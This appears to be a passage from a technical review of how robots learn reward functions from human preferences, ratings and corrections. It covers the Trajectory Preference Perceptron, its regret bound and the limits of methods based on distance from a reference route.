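*Asking Smarter Questions* adjusts the robot's belief about the reward weights before the first question. The robot keeps what it learned about features the user controlled well, such as tilt, and discards what it learned about features the user seems to have neglected, such as distance to the laptop. If a language model judges a feature irrelevant to the task, the robot starts with a weight near zero for it. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the neglected features, so the information criterion selects questions about them. The robot can also tell the user which feature to concentrate on when answering.

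### Asking for more than an overall verdict

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* collects a separate comparison for each criterion, such as speed or hygiene. A neural network takes the name of the criterion as text and gives each trajectory a score on it. The probability that a person prefers A on criterion c is

P(A preferred on c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)).

The score r is a sum over time steps, but each term can depend on everything that has happened so far, so r can capture something like the mug's worst tilt.

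The robot learns a policy that takes the desired score on each criterion as an input, rather than combining the scores into one reward, so a person can later ask for a faster or more careful movement without retraining the policy.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) describes R4, a method in which people rate one trajectory at a time, for example as bad, neutral or good. The learner takes one trajectory from each class, ranks them by predicted return and compares the ranks with the ratings. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 0 but the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is the mean squared difference, (1 + 0 + 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Ordinary ranks change in jumps, so R4 uses a smooth approximation that has a gradient.

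A user can provide many comparisons with little effort by rating trajectories. If a user sorts 100 trajectories into four classes of 25, the ratings imply an order for 3,750 pairs, but not for pairs within the same class.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward minimizes the loss if and only if it ranks every trajectory in a higher-rated class above every trajectory in a lower-rated one. Many rewards may meet this condition. The proof assumes that the ratings contain no mistakes and that the model can represent the user's true reward.

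### Results with simulated users

Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users with different true weights. The correlation between the true and learned rewards reached 0.998 for a lunar lander, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 for a delivery robot choosing a route. A method that planned with its average belief and added random exploration levelled off at around 0.6. On the delivery task, random trajectories in randomly changed scenes were competitive with CRED. However, these trajectories didn't have to reach the destination, and people later found them harder to judge.

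*Asking Smarter Questions* used simulated users who neglected one or two features in their ten demonstrations. Starting from the corrected belief instead of the usual one raised the true reward of the robot's top-ranked trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8%, came after four questions in one of the 20 settings.

Telling the simulated user which feature to focus on helped at first. But when the user had neglected only one feature, the results later got worse, because answers about one feature don't show how to balance it against the others.

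Kharyal and colleagues compared R4 with another rating method and three comparison methods on six simulated movement tasks. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods on three tasks and reached higher final returns on four tasks. Each method received the same number of ratings or comparisons. Because each comparison covers two trajectories, the comparison methods used feedback on twice as many trajectories as R4. The ratings came from the true reward, which makes them more consistent than a person's.

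### Results with people

Tung and colleagues also tested CRED with 25 people, who answered six questions per task with each method. In the coffee task, the median correlation with the true reward was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random scenes, and 0.51 for planning with the average belief. CRED's advantage over random trajectories was not statistically significant, and the researchers suspect that a few participants didn't follow the instructions. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38, and CRED was significantly better than both alternatives.

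The researchers had told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics, because they needed a true reward to compare with. The study therefore shows that people can pass on a given preference in a few answers, but not how well the method works when people have to decide for themselves what they want.

The same limitation applies to the study in *Asking Smarter Questions*, which gave its 12 participants a list of four goals for carrying a mug. After ten questions, the corrected starting belief and the hints about where to focus had each significantly improved the learned reward, and together they improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify them from a real person's demonstrations.

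The participants rated the physical demand of answering comparison questions at 3.8, compared with 31.7 for 12 people in an earlier study who guided a robot arm by hand. They rated overall workload at 17.4, compared with 24.2 in the earlier study, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering comparison questions clearly takes less physical effort than guiding the arm, but there is little evidence that it takes less mental effort.

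In *Freeform Preference Learning*, people compared videos of a real robot arm doing four tasks. The policies trained on separate criteria averaged a 75% success rate, compared with 37% for the best alternative, which imitated the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts. A policy trained on overall preferences reached 34%, even though it used about as many labels. Each method had 20 trials per task.

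One of these tasks favoured the new method, because the robot had to put a cube in whichever of three bowls a person requested, and a single score for overall quality doesn't specify a bowl. Without that task, the new method's advantage is still large, with averages of 73% and 40%. People wrote their own criteria only for the task of putting toast on a plate, while the researchers fixed the criteria in advance for the other three. The results are therefore mostly evidence for using separate criteria, not for letting people write their own.

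In the study of R4, eight people each rated 100 short trajectories in one or both of two simulated tasks, using between 4 and 12 classes. On both tasks, agents trained with R4 learned faster and reached higher returns than agents trained with the other rating method. The study didn't test a method that learns from comparisons, so the evidence that R4 can do better than comparisons comes only from experiments with simulated feedback.

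The participants often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. They may have made mistakes, or they may have cared about something that the task's reward leaves out. Either way, their ratings don't meet the proof's assumption of perfect ratings, although R4 did only slightly worse with them than with simulated ratings.

### A guarantee for an imperfect rater

*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee for an algorithm called Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning. The robot starts with N existing comparisons, which give it a belief about the reward and the transitions. In each of K rounds, it draws two guesses from this belief, plans the best policy for each, and asks a rater to compare one trajectory from each policy. After the last round, it plans with the most probable reward and transitions.

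The rater can be wrong in two ways. First, their estimate of the true weights θ can be inaccurate. It is drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and standard deviation 1/λ for each weight, so a larger λ means that the rater knows the reward better. Second, their answers don't always match their estimate. They follow the Bradley–Terry model with the estimated weights and rationality β, so a larger β means that the answers reflect the estimate more reliably.

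The proof assumes a finite number of states S and actions m, episodes of H steps, and a reward that is linear in known features. The best policy must also have some chance of visiting every state at every step. With high probability, the expected return of the final policy then falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to

√(δ₂ S² m H³ / K),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The quantity δ₂ shrinks exponentially as N grows, and also depends on β and λ. Asking four times as many questions roughly halves the bound.

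This result applies to a robot that updates its belief exactly, which is rarely practical. Agnihotri and colleagues tested an approximate version that must be given β and λ. In two small simulated tasks, this version found better policies when the rater was more competent and when the robot started with more comparisons.

The bound shrinks to zero as K grows, even if the rater knows little about the reward, which is hard to reconcile with the rater model. Suppose the robot has to choose between two actions, and the reward has a single feature that makes the first action better by 1. If λ = 1, there is a 16% chance that the rater's estimate has the wrong sign. In that case the rater prefers the second action, and asking more questions only makes the robot more confident in the wrong choice. The guarantee therefore seems to need the further assumption that the rater's estimate of the reward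 is accurate enough to identify the best policy.

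## Can a robot learn from users who only improve on its proposals?

When a robot asks a user to compare two trajectories, it chooses both. In coactive learning, the robot proposes only one trajectory, and the user responds with a better one.

In *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012) developed the idea for search engines and film recommendations. If a user clicks on results further down a page, the search engine can infer that the user would have preferred those results at the top. To check this, they used data from 16 students who had searched for answers to ten questions. They moved the clicked results to the top and scored the new ranking with relevance judgements from five other people. The new ranking scored higher than the original for about 60% of queries and lower for about 10%.

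Shivaswamy and Joachims describe feedback as the result of "an approximate utility-maximizing search" over the options the user happens to consider. This also explains the odd phrase "utility maximizing agent" in Jain and colleagues' 2015 paper. Such a user wants the best trajectory but chooses the best one they find.

### Proposals and corrections

In Jain and colleagues' system, each round starts with a task, such as moving a mug past a laptop. A planner generates trajectories by random search. This tends to return many similar paths, so the planner also adds imaginary obstacles to force detours. The robot scores the trajectories and proposes the highest-scoring one. Users watch the proposal in a simulator first, because early proposals can be far from what they want.

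Users can improve a proposal by re-ranking: they look through the other trajectories in order of score and click on the first one better than the robot's choice. They can also move a single waypoint of the proposed trajectory. On Baxter, they do this by holding the robot's wrist, which switches on a "zero-G" mode that makes the arm feel almost weightless. The other robot, PR2, has no such mode, so users drag the waypoint on a screen. Moving a waypoint is useful when every trajectory in the list is bad, since re-ranking can't produce a new one.

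### What the score measures

The score is linear, s(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), where x is the context, y is the trajectory and w is the weights to be learned. The researchers designed the features φ by hand.

Seventy-five of the features describe the trajectory as a whole. Of these, 27 measure the arm's posture, 28 measure how the carried object tilts and shakes, and 20 measure its distance from the goal and from nearby surfaces. The robot calculates most of them separately for the beginning, middle and end of the movement, so it can learn, for example, that care matters most when putting something down.

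The remaining features describe pairs of objects. Each object has yes-or-no properties such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. When the carried object passes near or over another one, the robot records the distance between them in three directions and whether the other object is directly underneath. Each pair of properties has a separate weight for each of these four measurements, so six properties give 36 pairs and 144 weights. What the robot learns about carrying liquids past a laptop therefore also applies to a phone.

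This only works if the robot knows the objects' properties. Jain and colleagues gave every algorithm they tested complete knowledge of the objects. A real robot that failed to recognise a laptop as electronic wouldn't apply what it had learned about liquids and electronics.

### The perceptron update

All the weights start at zero. After each correction, the robot adds the features of the corrected trajectory ȳ and subtracts those of its own proposal y:

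w ← w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y).

This algorithm applies the Preference Perceptron, which Shivaswamy and Joachims had already presented in *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (2011), to trajectories. Jain and colleagues call it the Trajectory Preference Perceptron.

Suppose the score for the mug task has only two features, the route's length in units of 10 cm and the number of time steps near the laptop. The straight route has features (6.0, 4), the near route (7.8, 1) and the wide route (9.8, 0). The user likes the near route best. With zero weights all three routes tie, and the robot happens to propose the straight one. The user changes it to the near route, so the update is (7.8, 1) − (6.0, 4) = (1.8, −3).

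The second weight is now negative, as it should be. But the first is positive, so the learned reward is higher for longer routes, simply because the better route was longer. The robot proposes the wide route next, and the user has to correct it again.

| Robot proposes | User changes it to | Change in weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Near | (1.8, −3) | (1.8, −3) |
| Wide | Near | (−2, 1) | (−0.2, −2) |
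| Wide | Near | (−2, 1) | (−2.2, −1) |
| Straight | Near | (1.8, −3) | (−0.4, −4) |
| Wide | Near | (−2, 1) | (−2.4, −3) |
| Near | No change | None | (−2.4, −3) |

After five corrections the robot proposes the near route, and the weights stop changing. They give a penalty *a* of 0.24 per centimetre and a penalty *b* of 3 per time step near the laptop, so *b* = 12.5*a*. The near route is best when *b* is between 6*a* and 20*a*, so the learned value is within the correct range.

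### How much better does a correction have to be?

Let s* be the user's hidden score and y* the best trajectory according to that score. Feedback is strictly α-informative if

s*(ȳ) − s*(y) ≥ α [s*(y*) − s*(y)],

where α is above 0 and at most 1. In other words, each correction closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the proposal and the best trajectory.

A different user, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 3, gives the straight route a score of −18, the near route −10.8 and the wide route −9.8. If this user changes the straight route to the near one, the score rises by 7.2 out of a possible 8.2. The correction is therefore α-informative for any α up to about 0.88, even though the user prefers the wide route.

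People sometimes improve a trajectory by less than this or make it worse, so the general definition subtracts a slack ξ from the right-hand side. If the robot proposed the near route and the same user changed it to the straight one by mistake, the score would fall by 7.2. With α = 0.5, the definition requires a gain of at least 0.5, so the slack would be 7.7. A weaker version requires the condition to hold only on average over the user's possible responses, so good corrections can make up for bad ones.

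Any feedback fits the definition if the slack is large enough. The robot never estimates α or ξ, and it makes the same update whether the user is careful or careless. Jain and colleagues write that their approach "models sub-optimality in user feedback", which is true of their analysis but not of the algorithm.

### The regret bound

The robot's average regret over T rounds is

REG = (1/T) Σ [s*(yₜ*) − s*(yₜ)].

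Jain and colleagues adapt Shivaswamy and Joachims' proof that this regret shrinks. They assume that the hidden score is linear in the same features, s* = w* · φ, and that the feature vector has length at most C, a constant. The update in round t is Δₜ = φ(ȳₜ) − φ(yₜ).

The proof starts by showing that the learned weights grow slowly. The squared length of the weight vector changes as follows:

‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ · Δₜ + ‖Δₜ‖².

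The middle term is never positive, because the robot proposed the trajectory that scores highest under its current weights, so the correction can't score higher. The last term is at most 4C². Since the weights start at zero, their length after T rounds is at most 2C√T.

The next step relates the weights to the user's improvements. Each update adds w* · Δₜ to the product w* · w, and this is exactly the amount by which the user improved the trajectory in that round. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths, so

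Σ [s*(ȳₜ) − s*(yₜ)] = w* · w_T₊₁ ≤ 2C‖w*‖√T.

The total improvement can therefore grow no faster than √T, so the average improvement per round must shrink toward zero, and the user eventually finds little to fix.

Finally, the definition of α-informative feedback turns a limit on improvement into a limit on regret:

s*(yₜ*) − s*(yₜ) ≤ (1/α)[s*(ȳₜ) − s*(yₜ) + ξₜ].

Adding this up over all rounds and dividing by T gives

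REG ≤ 2C‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (1/(αT)) Σ ξₜ.

(Equation 14 in the 2015 paper subtracts the slack in the last step instead of adding it, which would mean that worse feedback lowers the bound. This is only a slip, because the final bound in the paper has the correct sign.)

Suppose C and ‖w*‖ are both 1, so that regret can't exceed 2, and let α be 0.5.

| Rounds | Bound with no slack | Bound with a slack of 0.05 in every round |
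|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.79 | 1.89 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.10 |

A constant slack ξ leaves a regret floor of ξ/α, here 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, however long the robot trains. A user who tilts the mug slightly with every push may produce slack in every round, and more corrections of the same kind won't remove it. Regret likewise levelled off above zero in a web search test by Shivaswamy and Joachims, where the simulated user followed relevance ratings that no linear score could fit perfectly.

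After five rounds the bound is 1.79 out of a maximum of 2, which is too loose to explain why a robot would learn from a handful of corrections. In practice, learning can be much faster than the bound suggests. When Shivaswamy and Joachims reduced α from 1 to 0.1, the bound became ten times larger, but the actual regret rose by much less, partly because many corrections were better than the minimum required.

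### Can another algorithm do better?

No algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in every case. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove this with a sequence of tasks in which each task depends on a new feature, so feedback from earlier rounds doesn't help.

With a fixed number of features n, faster learning is possible. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025), in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, study a learner that sees the user's choice after each prediction. If the user always chooses the best option, which corresponds to α = 1, their method's total regret grows only like n ln T. The average regret therefore shrinks like n ln T / T. If the user's choices fall short of the best by Δ_T in total, the bound on total regret becomes

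n ln T + √(Δ_T n ln T),

up to a constant factor. However, Sakaue and colleagues measure regret against the option that the user chose, so a robot that only matches a mediocre user has no regret by their measure. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) continues this line of work with a method whose total regret stays below a constant.

More general methods don't always give a useful guarantee for weak feedback. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) treats coactive learning as one case of a broader algorithm for robots. Its general analysis gives a bound of order T + √T on total regret, which would allow the robot to make the same mistake forever. To get a bound of order √T, the paper has to use the original coactive proof.

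### Good proposals without the right weights

The theorem in Jain and colleagues' paper bounds how much worse the robot's proposals are than the best trajectories. It doesn't show that the learned weights approach the user's, so it doesn't support their claim that the score function "theoretically converges to user's hidden function".

In the example with five corrections, the weights stopped at *b* = 12.5*a*. The user's true ratio *b*/*a* could be 7 or 19, and the robot's regret would still be zero. The difference would matter in a new scene where avoiding one time step near the laptop takes a 15 cm detour. A user with *b* = 19*a* would want the detour, but the robot wouldn't take it. The robot would then learn more about the ratio from the user's correction, but only because it had made a mistake.

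An average regret near zero also doesn't rule out terrible proposals, as long as they become rarer. A robot that made a terrible proposal in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would make 20 in the first 400 rounds and 100 in the first 10,000, yet its average regret after T rounds would still fall like 1/√T. That guarantee may be enough for film recommendations, but it is weak for a robot moving a knife near a person.

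The proof also requires the correction to score no higher than the proposal under the robot's current weights, which not every kind of correction guarantees. Re-ranking meets this condition because the user picks from a list that the robot has already ranked. But moving a waypoint by hand can create a trajectory that the planner missed and that the robot would have scored higher than its proposal. In that case the middle term in the first step is positive, and the weights can grow faster than the proof allows. A perfect planner would prevent this, but a planner that relies on random sampling can miss the highest-scoring trajectory.

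### Tests on rated trajectories

Jain and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 grocery checkout tasks for Baxter and 35 household tasks for PR2. Experts rated 1,300 grocery trajectories and 2,100 household trajectories from 1 to 5. The main measure, nDCG@1, is the rating of the robot's top-ranked trajectory divided by the best rating available. For example, if the top-ranked trajectory has a rating of 4 and the best has a 5, nDCG@1 is 0.8.

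The robots started each task with no training and received 20 rounds of feedback. These are the average scores over those rounds:

| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Planner with no preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| MMP-online | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Trajectory Preference Perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

MMP-online is a version of maximum margin planning that treats every correction as an optimal demonstration. If the user clicks on the first trajectory that beats the robot's proposal, MMP-online treats it as better than everything further down the list too. Later clicks often contradict this, and the contradictions accumulate. The perceptron treats the correction only as better than the proposal. On household tasks such as pouring, where the main concern is the object itself, MMP-online scored 0.83 and the perceptron 0.93. The gap was wider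 on household tasks with a person nearby, where the scores were 0.36 and 0.78.

This is good evidence that a method learns less well when it treats an improvement as the best possible answer. It doesn't show that the perceptron is the best way to learn from improvements, because MMP-online was the only other method that learned from the feedback on these tasks. Shivaswamy and Joachims ran a fairer test on web search, comparing the perceptron with a ranking method that also assumed only that each correction was better than the proposal. The perceptron had lower regret for most of the test and ran in about 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the ranking method.

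Neither robot paper states who supplied the feedback in the offline tests. Both say the algorithms never received the experts' ratings, which served only for evaluation. The tests needed a great many clicks, so the researchers may have simulated a user who clicked according to those ratings. If so, the same ratings determined both the feedback and the final scores, and the simulated user was more consistent than a person would be.

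### How much do the features contribute?

Much of the robot's performance depends on the hand-built features. Jain and colleagues repeated the grocery test with one group of features at a time. The features for the carried object's movement scored 0.86, almost as much as the full set. Those for the arm's posture scored 0.80, those for pairs of object properties 0.76, and those for distances from goals and surfaces 0.75. A designer who already knows that tilt and shaking matter has solved a large part of the problem. But the features can't explain the perceptron's advantage over MMP-online, which used the same ones.

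They also helped the robot with new tasks. A robot that had trained on other tasks ranked trajectories better from the start than an untrained one, although the untrained robot eventually caught up. New tasks were hardest when both the object and its surroundings were unfamiliar.

Jain and colleagues also compared the perceptron with a ranking method that had learned from the experts' ratings on other tasks. The ranking method did better at first, but the perceptron overtook it after about five rounds of feedback. Only the perceptron received feedback on the new task, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of adapting to a task than for a weakness in expert ratings.

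### The Baxter and PR2 studies

Five undergraduates who weren't involved in the research each trained Baxter on ten grocery tasks, and two other undergraduates trained PR2 on household tasks. They all gave feedback until they were satisfied with the robot's top-ranked trajectory.

The Baxter users needed about three re-rankings and two waypoint corrections per task, which took an average of 5.5 minutes. The fastest user averaged 4.6 minutes and the slowest 7.8. People mostly used re-ranking for easy tasks and moved more waypoints as the tasks became harder. The two PR2 users needed a similar amount of feedback, about four to six pieces per task. Both already knew the software for moving waypoints on a screen, and the researchers didn't report their times.

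Users then rated the final trajectories from 1 to 5. The Baxter users gave their own trajectories an average of 3.8 and other users' about 3.6. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6, regardless of direction, and conclude that preferences varied only slightly. Two of the five users rated other people's trajectories higher than their own. The robot learned something useful from a few corrections, but there is little sign that it learned each person's particular preferences.

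The study was small, and the users judged their own work. It also didn't test the claim that improving a trajectory is easier than demonstrating one, because nobody demonstrated complete trajectories for comparison.

### Correcting a robot while it moves

In Jain's system, the robot learns between attempts, whereas Losey and colleagues let people push the arm during the task so that the robot can change the rest of the same movement. The robot first infers the path the person intended by bending its planned path in the direction of the push, which also shifts the neighbouring waypoints. It then subtracts the features of the original path from those of the bent path, multiplies the difference by a learning rate, and adds the result to its reward weights.

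This update is essentially the same as the Preference Perceptron's, but Losey and colleagues derive it from a different user model, using a series of approximations. They assume that the person approximately maximises reward without moving the arm too far from its plan.

The update has the same weakness as in the mug example, where the robot learned to assign higher reward to long routes. Losey and colleagues simulated a user who wanted the arm closer to the table but also tended to pull it towards their own body. The user had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, compared with 3.56 when it updated only the feature that had changed most.

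The researchers also ran a study in which people pushed a seven-joint robot arm to correct it. Participants spent less time and effort correcting a robot that learned from their pushes than one that returned to its original plan. As in the studies of comparison questions, the researchers chose the goal and showed it to the participants.

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) interprets a person's pushes together, because a person may need several connected pushes to express one preference. Earlier methods also simplify the problem by treating each push as separate evidence.

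In *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), the robot uses human corrections to find out which joints people tend to move together and how far, instead of treating each correction as the target. It then tries out changes within those limits and keeps the ones that earn more task reward. An imperfect correction therefore does less harm, but somebody has to supply the task reward, which the other methods are trying to learn.

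Researchers have also applied learning from improvements to language models, whose users often edit a draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) assumes that users are more likely to change a worse response into a better one than the reverse. It also assumes that users have some chance of producing the best response from any draft. Coactive learning doesn't need this second assumption.

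### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When a user pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop, the push also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, so the robot can't tell which change the user wanted. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests that the user move the laptop instead. The robot repeats the same movement while the user rearranges the scene until the movement is acceptable. Since the robot's motion stays the same, only the object that moved can explain why the movement became acceptable.

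They tested this in a scene where a harmless cup stood next to the laptop. From corrections to the arm, all the models learned to treat the area around both objects as bad. From changes to the scene, one model learned to avoid only the laptop. Two others also learned from these changes but marked too wide an area as bad. Like Jain's robot, the successful model relied on hand-built features and known object types. The researchers made all the corrections themselves and have not yet tested whether ordinary users would think of moving the laptop.

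### Learning from when people step in

A correction also shows when the user lost patience with the robot. Two papers from 2026 use this information, and both draw on a study in which 120 people supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its success would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed preset movements, and everyone received the full bonus.

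Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, predicted when people would intervene. A model using seven features of the robot's motion did better than the usual Boltzmann approach, which uses only the path's efficiency. Timing also helped identify the intended hole from the first moments of a correction, if the correction came within the first 90% of the movement. When the researchers included later corrections, timing made the estimates worse. By the time people let go of the arm, its position showed the goal so clearly that timing added nothing.

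In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald turned the 876 corrections that came within the first 90% of the movement into comparisons. In some, they ranked the corrected motion above the rest of the robot's plan, either as a whole or at each of 30 matching points. In others, they compared parts of the motion before the person stepped in, assuming in one version that it got steadily worse and in another that it improved at first and then got worse.

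They learned a value function from these comparisons. It scores the robot's behaviour relative to a possible goal, and they used it to infer where the person wanted the shape to go. The table shows the error in the inferred goals, measured by KL divergence, where zero is a perfect match.

| Comparisons used | Linear value function | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Whole correction against the robot's plan | 1.70 | 0.70 |
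| Correction against the plan at 30 points | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Motion gets worse until the person steps in | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| Motion improves, then gets worse | 2.57 | 0.24 |

The perceptron also uses a linear score and makes one comparison per correction, so it most resembles the entry with an error of 1.70. The features and task differ, so this isn't a test of Jain's method, but it suggests that a robot can learn much more from a correction by looking at its parts and using a more flexible score.

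The comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting when a person would step in. The version in which the motion gets steadily worse was off by about 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 seconds for the 30-point comparisons. Combining the two worked well on both tasks, though not significantly better than the best single version on either. The combination also worked about as well for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

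Wang and Fitzgerald trained the value functions with the correct goals, which a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't have. They also haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so we don't know whether people would need to correct it less often.

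## Where do the two earlier methods fall short for trajectory preferences?

Jain and colleagues presented learning from improvements as an advance on both Wilson's comparisons and Calinon's demonstrations, but they argued this in a few sentences and didn't test it. In their view, the earlier methods don't model sub-optimal feedback, don't provably converge to what the user wants, don't account for the objects around the robot, and don't handle arms with many joints. Some of these criticisms fit one method much better than the other, and Jain and colleagues don't mention a serious problem that both methods share.

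### Sub-optimal feedback

Suppose the user wants the mug to pass 15 cm from the laptop. The robot proposes 2 cm, and over three rounds the user corrects this to 6, 10 and 14 cm, none of which is optimal.

Wilson's learner could use all of the corrections, because each one is also a comparison. The user preferred 6 cm to 2, 10 to 6, and 14 to 10, and any target beyond 12 cm explains all three choices. The criticism is unfair to Wilson and colleagues, because the user never has to produce good behaviour. Their model also allows for wrong answers when the two options are close. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, likewise describe people's rankings as noisier when the robot's movements look alike.

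The criticism does fit Calinon's method. If the robot treats the three corrected movements as demonstrations, it averages them and passes at 10 cm, ignoring that each improved on the last. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also distinguishes demonstrations from corrections in its definitions. It generally assumes that a demonstration is optimal for the user's internal reward, while a correction only has to be better than the original.

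Consistent errors are harder for all three methods. Suppose the user watches from an angle that makes every gap look 5 cm wider than it is, so they want 15 cm but are satisfied at 10 cm. Wilson's learner infers a target of 10 cm, and more answers only strengthen that estimate. In Calinon's method, the demonstrations cluster around 10 cm, so the robot gives that distance a high weight. Jain's robot learns 10 cm too, because the user stops correcting it there. The slack term in the regret bound accounts for such errors but doesn't remove them.

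Jain and colleagues tested weaker feedback in 2015. In one version, the user picked the best of the robot's top five trajectories, and in another, the best of five random ones. The robot learned more slowly with the random five but still improved. This is evidence that the algorithm can learn from small improvements. The tests provide little evidence about biased users, because the user in both versions chose the best trajectory offered.

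### Guarantees

Neither earlier paper proves that its method learns what the user wants. Calinon and colleagues derive the movement that minimises their imitation metric at each step, but this only shows how to follow a cost that has already been learned. Wilson and colleagues observe that the learned policy will perform as well as the expert's if the posterior concentrates on the expert's policy, but they don't prove that it does. They also mention that query by committee, the method for training classifiers that inspired query by disagreement, has theoretical guarantees, but they don't extend these to policies.

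A proof for Wilson's method may well be possible if the expert answers exactly as the model assumes and the questions can distinguish between policies. Still, unlike the earlier papers, Jain and colleagues' paper has a theorem, although the theorem proves less than they claim.

### Objects in the scene

Wilson's policies choose actions from features of the state, such as the angle of a pole. A designer could add the laptop's position to the state so that the policy could respond to it. But if the laptop stays still, its position is the same in every segment, so it adds nothing to the distance between segments, which is supposed to explain the user's answers.

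Suppose the target passes 15 cm from the laptop, one segment passes at 10 cm and another at 20 cm. Both segments are 5 cm from the target, so the model predicts that the user will choose each of them half the time. Someone worried about spilling coffee on the keyboard would choose the 20 cm segment almost every time.

Calinon's robot adapts to one kind of context, the position of the object it handles. In the chess task, it records where its hand is relative to the queen, so it can find the piece on a new square. It doesn't record where the other pieces are and avoids them only by staying close to the demonstrated path, so it would knock over a bishop that someone had moved into that path.

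Adding the hand's position relative to the bishop to the cost would pull the hand towards its usual position relative to the bishop, when the user only wants it to stay clear. The method also cannot apply what it learned about a laptop to a phone, whereas Jain's robot can. The criticism about context is therefore largely right for both methods, although Jain's robot needed a person to choose the object properties and label the objects.

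### Arms with many joints

The criticism about scale is weak against Calinon and colleagues, whose robot already used 11 degrees of freedom: eight arm joints, one torso joint and the opening and closing of two hands. Each of Baxter's arms has seven joints. Jain and colleagues claim to go beyond earlier applications by combining such arms with varied objects and constraints, so their claim mostly repeats the point about context.

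The objection is stronger against Wilson and colleagues, whose largest policy had 100 parameters and chose among five actions. If each joint of a seven-joint arm can turn either way or stay still, the arm has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible actions. With 14 state features (the angle and speed of each joint), a policy of the kind they used would need 14 × 2,187 = 30,618 parameters.

However, a policy that computes seven joint speeds directly as weighted sums of the same features needs only 98 weights, about as many as their bicycle policy. The number of joints alone therefore doesn't rule out the method, though such a simple policy might not be able to carry a mug around a laptop.

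### Two good routes with a bad one between them

Both earlier methods evaluate a movement by its distance from a reference, which limits the preferences they can represent. Suppose the laptop is directly in the robot's way. The user is happy for the mug to pass 10 cm to the left or right, but not over the keyboard. Because the route over the keyboard is halfway between the other two, neither method can rank it below both.

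To prove this, let u and v be the two side routes, m = (u + v)/2 the route halfway between them at every time step, and r a reference route. For Wilson's distance, the triangle inequality gives, at each step,

‖m − r‖ = ‖½(u − r) + ½(v − r)‖ ≤ ½‖u − r‖ + ½‖v − r‖.

The same holds for the actions. The inequality still holds after adding up the time steps and averaging over the routes the target policy might take. The middle route's distance is therefore at most the average of the other two, so it can't be larger than both.

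For Calinon's metric, write q(z) = zᵀWz, where W is the weight matrix. Multiplying out the terms gives

½q(u − r) + ½q(v − r) − q(m − r) = ¼q(u − v) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because W is an inverse covariance, so q is never negative. So again the middle route can't cost more than both of the others.

The proof for Wilson's distance assumes that all routes start in the same state, as the segments in his queries do. For Calinon's metric, the proof applies exactly to the hand's position. Halfway joint angles don't put the hand exactly halfway, so the result holds only over small movements when the joint-angle term is included, because the relation between joint angles and hand position is nearly linear there.

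The table shows the scores at the moment the mug passes the laptop, measured in centimetres except for H.

| Score | Left | Over the laptop | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from a target that always goes left (lower is better) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Distance from a target that goes left half the time and right half the time (lower is better) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| H after equal numbers of demonstrations on each side (lower is better) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
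| Clearance from the laptop (higher is better) | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose the user compares the middle route with each side route and prefers the side route both times. Any target policy that makes one of these answers more likely makes the other less likely, so no target policy can give the pair a probability above ¼, the same as coin tosses. The probability of ten such pairs is below one in a million under any target policy.

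No target fits these answers better than the one that goes left and right equally often. So Wilson's learner might still find a policy that avoids the laptop, but only by treating the user's very clear answers as guesses.

The problem is worse for Calinon's method, because the average of the demonstrations goes straight over the laptop and gets a perfect score. A good teacher, who shows all the variation the task allows, could easily cause this by demonstrating routes on both sides. The error in the 2007 covariance formula can make this worse. If one Gaussian with a variance of 1 covers each side, the formula leaves out the gap between them, and H for the side routes rises from 1 to 200.

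In Calinon's sugar task, the robot used whichever hand had the lower cost H. This suggests a way around the problem, because taking the lower of two costs allows two separate good regions with a bad one between them. The same approach would work for the two routes around the laptop if somebody sorted the demonstrations by side.

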